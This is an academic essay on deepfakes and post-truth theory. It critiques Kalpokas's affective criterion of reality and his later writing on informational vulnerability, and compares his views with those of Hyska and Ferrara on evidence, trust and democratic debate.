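Suppose a forged video shows a mayor taking an envelope of cash. A court has investigated and correctly found, in a long, dull record, that she took nothing. Rasa blames the mayor for closing her daughter's school, and Tomas has no strong opinion of the mayor. Let affect run from 0 to 10 and let k equal 1, so each person's affect score is also the reality score.

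| | Forged video | Court record |
|---|---|---|
| Rasa | 9 | 1 |
| Tomas | 4 | 2 |

The forgery is nine times as real as the court record to Rasa and twice as real to Tomas, even though they watched the same video and read the same record. These ratios don't depend on k, because k cancels when one score is divided by the other.

Now suppose the video is genuine and the court made a mistake, but Rasa and Tomas react as before. Every number in the table stays the same, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the mayor took the money.

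Learning that the video is a forgery can change the scores. Tomas's 4 might drop to 1, which would make the court record more real for him than the video. Rasa's score might drop only to 6, much like the people in the bribery experiment who accepted that the confession was fake and still relied on it. So the formula can capture the effect of discovering a falsehood, but not the falsehood itself.

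### Influence or truth

The best defence of Kalpokas is that he wants to measure influence, not truth. He qualifies "real" in a parenthesis: "at least in terms of affecting understanding and causing decisions". In *Joy to the World*, he denies that people in a post-truth culture think their reactions alter the facts: "nobody expects the facts to change". What matters in that culture is which claims the public prefers, and he draws on the idea of an "affect economy", in which a thing is valued by the intensity of the reactions it provokes.

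Read this way, the scores are useful. To predict whether Rasa will join a protest against the mayor, we should use the 9 and ignore the court record. The criterion also suits cases of abuse in virtual worlds, since it would be wrong to tell the victims that nothing real had happened just because nobody touched them.

This reading gives him a partial answer to the charge of relativism. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and harmless to most people, and it isn't relativist to say so. Similarly, "the video is very real to Rasa" could be a fact about Rasa that Tomas can accept. But then at least the strength of her reaction must be a fact regardless of what anyone else feels about it, so the criterion can't be the only test of reality.

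The defence also makes the proposal more modest. If "real to Rasa" just means "influential with Rasa", the second phrase is clearer, and researchers were already measuring how media influence people. Kalpokas clearly wants more, since he says that reality "must, instead, be measured primarily through affective capacity". Yet he also writes about false opinions, misinformation and people who misperceive the physical world, all of which require the world to be a certain way regardless of how anyone reacts.

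If the criterion replaces the ordinary test, it does lead to relativism. Rasa would have one reality and Tomas another, and neither could be wrong about the mayor. Kalpokas concedes that his proposal may look like "a highly relativist solution", and his whole answer is that it "adheres closely to the problematisation of reality" he has described. The proposal may well fit that confused situation, but this doesn't answer the objection that people who adopted the criterion could no longer call anyone mistaken.

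We can take affect seriously and still distinguish a strong reaction from a correct one. Langlois and Sharp (2026), in *Affect, Certainty, and Mis/Disinformation*, also borrow from Spinoza, and they retell an Indian parable in which a man enters a dark room, mistakes a coiled rope for a snake and runs away shouting. They don't blame him, because running would have saved him from a real snake. They are more interested in what happens if he later insists that he saw it move. They call this "affective certainty" and argue that fact-checking alone rarely dislodges it, but they never doubt that he was wrong about the rope.

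Their other example is the flavouring monosodium glutamate. For decades, people in North America have blamed it for headaches and sluggishness after eating Chinese food. According to Langlois and Sharp, studies found that most of these people did not react when they didn't know it was in their food. The people who complained weren't lying about how they felt, but Langlois and Sharp trace the reaction to anti-Asian prejudice that they had absorbed from stories about Chinese food. Nobody could have discovered that cause by measuring how bad the headaches were.

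## What becomes of shared reality and democratic debate

In *Problematising reality*, Kalpokas predicts that people will enter personalised experience cocoons, and he expects society to fragment as they lose a common point of reference. In his discussion of deepfakes, people settle into these cocoons for pleasure, but when he turns to virtual influencers, he describes a campaign wrapping its audience "within a cocoon of misinformation". He doesn't say which kind he expects to matter more for politics.

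He also offers no theory of democratic deliberation. He never says what citizens must have in common to argue productively, so it is hard to tell how much of what they share the cocoons would destroy.

### What a debate needs

Suppose a town has to decide whether to close an old bridge. Residents can disagree bitterly about whether repairs are worth the money and still have a useful debate, but they need to agree on a few facts, such as that an engineer found cracks in the supports. They also need some sources that both sides accept, because almost nobody will climb under the bridge to check. And they need a way to correct mistakes. If the local paper prints the wrong repair cost, somebody has to notice, and most of the people who read the wrong figure have to see the correction.

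Personalised media cocoons would probably harm agreed facts least. Two neighbours can spend every evening watching different synthetic films and still agree that the bridge has cracks. Common sources would suffer more if the news itself varied between viewers. Kalpokas imagined a broadcast that shows each viewer a different soft drink. Such a broadcast could also show each viewer a different estimate for repairing the bridge, so neighbours would learn very little from hearing that a figure was on the evening news.

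The correction of public errors would suffer most, because people usually correct an error after coming across it themselves. If only forty residents see a false figure, chosen to anger them, they may never meet anyone who knows it is wrong. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, makes a similar point about institutions, which have long assumed that a rebuttal will reach the same audience as the falsehood.

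The war on Iran doesn't fit the idea of cocoons very well, because huge numbers of people saw the same fakes. When social media users dismissed the genuine photograph from Minab, they were looking at the same image as the journalists who had published it. They had a common point of reference but disagreed about whether to trust it, and they lacked a source that both sides would accept.

### Confusion and the stories that fill it

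In his 2024 article on information warfare, Kalpokas describes a different threat, in which hostile actors exploit citizens' confusion. Citizens face more information than they can handle, so they sort it by intuition and let platforms choose for them. Their political actions then depend largely on "haphazard encounters with opinion-congruent content". Synthetic media also make it harder for them to separate reality from fiction. In a real or perceived crisis, they turn to narratives to cope, and hostile actors supply narratives that serve their own purposes. These actors can exploit an existing crisis or manufacture one.

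During a long power cut in a border city, residents' phones might fill with clips of a burning substation, a minister boarding a plane and soldiers at a crossing, with nobody able to tell which are genuine. Without forging anything, someone could then post that the government sold the grid's spare parts and fled. That story would connect all the clips and be much easier to remember than a list of unverified reports.

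The argument is weakest where it moves from confusion to narrative. Someone who can't tell what is real may seize on a story, but may also suspend judgement, as some viewers of the Obama deepfake seem to have done when they answered "I don't know". Others stop following the news. In their 2026 article, Kalpokas and colleagues cite research by Tandoc and Kim on people who avoid news when they have too much of it. These people depend even more on whatever news they happen to encounter, which makes them more likely to endorse fake news. Avoidance may therefore also lead people to accept false stories, though less directly. But a citizen who has stopped following the news poses a different problem for a democracy from one who takes to the streets because of a false story.

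The audience also plays a different role here than in Kalpokas's 2019 theory of post-truth, in which people colluded in fictions that pleased them. The attackers aim at "hijacking audience cognitive processes", which sounds like something that happens to people against their will.

### Against nostalgia for truth

In the same year, Kalpokas took an almost opposite line in a chapter for Newman and Conrad's collection *Post-Truth Populism* (2024), written with Anna Bureiko, a Ukrainian journalist who turned to fact-checking during Russia's full-scale invasion. Kalpokas and Bureiko criticise writers who describe post-truth as a fall from an age of reason, a complaint they parody as "Make truth great again". They argue that no such age existed, and that these writers argue in the same way as the populists they condemn, claiming that somebody has stolen something precious and its defenders must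 take it back.

Kalpokas and Bureiko also object that people always apply the label to somebody else, and that it divides citizens into an informed elite and misguided masses. They point out that people have long used similar complaints about emotion and lack of reason to keep workers, women and colonial subjects out of public life.

Their alternative is a "tragic" view of politics, in which people have to make fundamental choices and defend them, sometimes with grave consequences, although nothing can finally prove those choices right. Disagreement is therefore a normal part of democracy. They draw on Marres, who argues that the statements everyone can accept tend to lie at the margins of public debate, while the claims at its centre are often unsettled.

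This works for some of the town's decisions, such as whether the bridge deserves the money more than the school does, which no engineer can settle. But an engineer can find out whether the bridge's supports have cracks. Kalpokas and Bureiko give honest claims in general an "equal claim to authority", and it would be dangerous to treat every honest resident's opinion about the cracks that way. They are right that nobody has a neutral standpoint, but that doesn't make all views of the supports equally well founded.

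The chapter is also hard to reconcile with *Problematising reality*. In 2020 Kalpokas feared that people would lose their common point of reference. In 2024 he and Bureiko deny that groups can have common ground at all, so that post-truth has "nothing to undermine in the first place". If that is true, cocoons can't take away a shared reality, because nobody ever had one. Both works would fit a weaker claim that people never shared their values or their picture of the world, but did share some evidence, and that synthetic media threaten this shared evidence. Kalpokas and Bureiko don't make this claim.

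Kalpokas and Bureiko do set limits on what counts as a legitimate contribution. They exclude people who deceive deliberately and claims that reduce others to a fixed and lesser kind. The rule against deception is less useful against deepfakes than it looks because, as they note, many people who share false content believe it. A man who forges a video of the mayor taking a bribe breaks the rule, but a neighbour who believes the video and shares it does not. To keep the forgery out of the debate, somebody has to check the video itself.

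Newman and Conrad, who edited the collection, take a different view in their introduction. They write that rational deliberation "seems all but impossible" and doubt that people still share a political world. That is closer to what Kalpokas wrote in 2020 than to his chapter in their book. Newman has also recommended *parrhesia*, the practice of speaking truth to power at personal risk, as an answer to post-truth. Kalpokas and Bureiko reject this because it assumes that there is always one truth to speak.

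### Sense before truth

In *Post-istina između politike i teorije* (2021), a joint review of Kalpokas's 2019 book and two others, Cvrtila begins by asking what post-truth is. Five years later, Kalpokas and colleagues propose studying "informational vulnerability" and leave aside whether a post-truth condition exists. They take the term from computer security, where a vulnerability is a weakness that attackers can exploit. In people, it means being susceptible to constructing or accepting faulty narratives, as everyone is to some degree.

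On this account, people are vulnerable because they want to understand their situation and know what to do more than they want the truth. A conspiracy theory meets that need by blaming events on a secret enemy. The enemy is frightening, but people can hope to understand or stop it, which they can't do with chance.

Kalpokas and colleagues don't conclude that facts are irrelevant. A false story may serve the same purpose for its believers as a true one, but it is still false. This view is a clear improvement on the affective criterion, which ignores whether a story is true.

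They then classify the ways a narrative can be inaccurate. An accurate narrative contains all the relevant facts, gives each its proper weight and connects them correctly. Their diagram of an accurate narrative shows one cause, C, producing two effects, A and B. For example, a hard frost might crack a town's bridge and burst its water main. The table applies their five faulty patterns to this example. It also lists the statements they use to illustrate the patterns, which come from a survey of 1,041 Lithuanian adults in autumn 2021, and the share of respondents who agreed with them.

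| Pattern | Mistake about the bridge | Survey statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited: part of the story is missing | The frost cracked the bridge, and nobody connects it with the water main | The CIA brought about the collapse of the Soviet Union | 22.2% |
| Biased: known facts get the wrong weight | There was a frost, but it hardly mattered | All politics is a puppet show in which everything is pulled by strings | 65.6% |
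| Illusionary: the facts are imaginary | Saboteurs attacked the bridge | Israel has active backstage influence on Lithuania's internal affairs | 20.4% |
| Misdirected: real facts have the wrong connection | The burst main cracked the bridge | Major Lithuanian media serve particular political or business groups | 60.4% |
| Distractive: attention goes elsewhere | Everyone talks about the mayor's holiday | None | – |

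These figures show how many people agreed with each statement, but not how they came to agree. Kalpokas and colleagues themselves assigned the statements to the patterns. Someone who blames the CIA for the Soviet collapse might know only part of the history or have imagined the rest. Someone who calls politics a puppet show may just be expressing disgust.

The statement about the media could be partly true. Kalpokas and colleagues treat it as a mistake about the direction of influence. They cite a book by Lašas, one of the three authors, for the finding that Lithuanian media can put substantial pressure on businesses and parties. But influence can run both ways, and some of the 60.4 per cent may have had good reasons for their answer.

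Synthetic media don't fit this scheme well. Kalpokas and colleagues write that a lack of critical thinking is both necessary and sufficient for these faulty patterns, but a careful juror who watches an excellent forgery may reason well from false evidence. The illusionary pattern comes closest to her case, but she didn't imagine what she saw, because someone made the video. They also trace vulnerability more to human perception than to technology, which leaves little room for what worried Kalpokas in 2020. The survey can't settle this because it predates current video generators.

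Kalpokas's treatment of two of his old sources shows most clearly how far he has moved. In 2020 he quoted Samuel Woolley's warning that synthetic media would challenge "what we know as reality" throughout society, and took the idea of a "climate of indeterminacy" from Vaccari and Chadwick. In the 2026 article, he and his colleagues place both works in a section called "Post-truth as moral and cultural decay", among accounts that find disorientation everywhere. They think the more radical of these accounts "miss the point", but they don't say whether they mean these two works, and elsewhere they cite Woolley to support their own argument.

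Epistemic confusion would belong on the same list. The views they question include the idea that people can no longer tell truth from falsehood, which is very close to what Kalpokas predicted in 2024. They don't mention that prediction or the 2020 commentary, so it is unclear whether he now regards either as a mistake. He hasn't reversed himself completely, however. The main argument in 2026 is a point he had already conceded in 2020, that people have always interpreted the world differently and often wrongly.

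Kalpokas also changed how he wrote about the future. In 2020 he thought it "only a matter of time" before people could no longer identify deepfakes, and he wrote of "an impending future" in which reality would be personal. In *Societies at an AI Crossroads* (2025), Kalpokas and Kalpokienė argue that AI is always a decision. If so, cocoons aren't inevitable either, because a broadcaster can decide not to vary the news from viewer to viewer, and a parliament can ban the practice. His earlier forecasts are compatible with this view only as warnings about what will happen if nobody intervenes.

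### Showing, telling and the cost of proof

Kalpokas writes mostly about audiences, while the philosopher Megan Hyska is more concerned with speakers. In *The politics of past and future*, she starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between telling and showing. A resident who tells her neighbour that the bridge has cracks relies on his trust in her. If she takes him under the bridge and points to the cracks, he can believe they exist even if he thinks she is a liar.

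Photographs let people show others things that were far away or long past. People could fake them from the nineteenth century on, but professional norms discouraged it. Hyska also draws on Regina Rini's argument that video, which was much harder to fake, could expose a false photograph. Now that anyone can generate a convincing picture, Hyska argues, presenting a photograph becomes more like presenting a drawing. The resident's picture will convince her neighbour only if he trusts her, so she is telling him about the cracks rather than showing them to him.

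Hyska thinks this matters even if everyone ends up believing the truth. In her example, a campaigner who has seen incriminating emails and a secret video asks a small business owner to help defeat a corrupt local politician. The owner could be refused a liquor licence for taking part, and has only the campaigner's word to go on. Even if everything the campaigner says is true, the two are not equals, because the campaigner acts on evidence and the owner acts on trust. Showing the owner the evidence would remove that inequality.

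Hyska and Kalpokas agree that convincing fakes change what people can do with genuine pictures. Like Kalpokas in 2020, Hyska values something shared, in her case an understanding of the past on which people can act together. But her argument doesn't depend on his claim that reality is becoming less stable. The affective criterion would not capture the loss she describes, since a trusted friend's account might move the business owner as much as the video would. She is also less fatalistic than Kalpokas was when he predicted a "slide towards epistemological anarchy", as she allows that new norms, or technical records of where a picture came from, might repair some of the damage.

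Her argument is stronger for one picture than for many. If a dozen strangers film the same cracks from different angles, the neighbour doesn't need to trust any of them very much, as long as they probably didn't work together. But one person can now generate a dozen clips and invent a dozen people to post them. Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, calls such invented people "credible witnesses" because their accounts look consistent over time and across platforms.

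Ferrara argues that single fakes are less dangerous than whole situations made from fake content, fake people and software that adapts its conversation to the target. In a fraud that Hong Kong police described in early 2024, an employee authorised large transfers after joining what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues. The fraud resembles Kalpokas's cocoon more than most political deepfakes do, because the criminals built an entire situation around one person. Ferrara also shares the fear that people will live in personalised realities they can't easily prove false from the inside.

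Kalpokas's "paradox" is that as synthetic content becomes common and hard to recognise, societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether. Suppose, for example, that a viewer can't tell genuine scandal videos from fakes, and 2 in every 100 she sees are fake. She can be 98 per cent confident that any one of them is genuine. If the number of fakes rises to 60 in 100, her confidence should fall to 40 per cent, even though the genuine videos are no worse than before.

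She isn't choosing a story because it pleases her, so this explanation of distrust differs from the one in Kalpokas's theory of post-truth. But the calculation doesn't justify discounting everything. If only 1 in 100 videos from a broadcaster is fake, she should keep believing that broadcaster. Ferrara himself expects people to rely more on authenticated channels, so "altogether" is too strong.

Even partial discounting means that everyone has to spend more time and money to establish what happened, which he calls an "epistemic tax". This will be hardest for people without lawyers, special tools or verified identities. In the town, the council can authenticate its engineer's report, while a tenant with a phone video of the cracks may struggle to get anyone to believe her. That would add to the inequality that worries Hyska.

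Ferrara disagrees most with Kalpokas's 2026 work, which treats vulnerability as a permanent feature of human life. Ferrara argues that forgery has changed in kind because it is now cheap, fast and easy to tailor. Both could be right, since people may be no more gullible than before but face many more attempts to fool them. Ferrara doesn't measure how much has changed. He supports his case with incidents chosen to illustrate different mechanisms and proposes measures for later research, such as how long a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic.

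His remedy also doesn't rely on the affective criterion. He wants institutions to trust evidence because it has passed through procedures others can audit, not because it looks authentic. A bank would confirm a large transfer through a separate channel, even if the face on the screen was familiar. This should work well inside a bank, where everyone has to follow the same procedure, but it is harder in public debate. A digital signature can prove that a broadcaster released a recording of the council meeting, but residents who despise the broadcaster may still reject what they hear.
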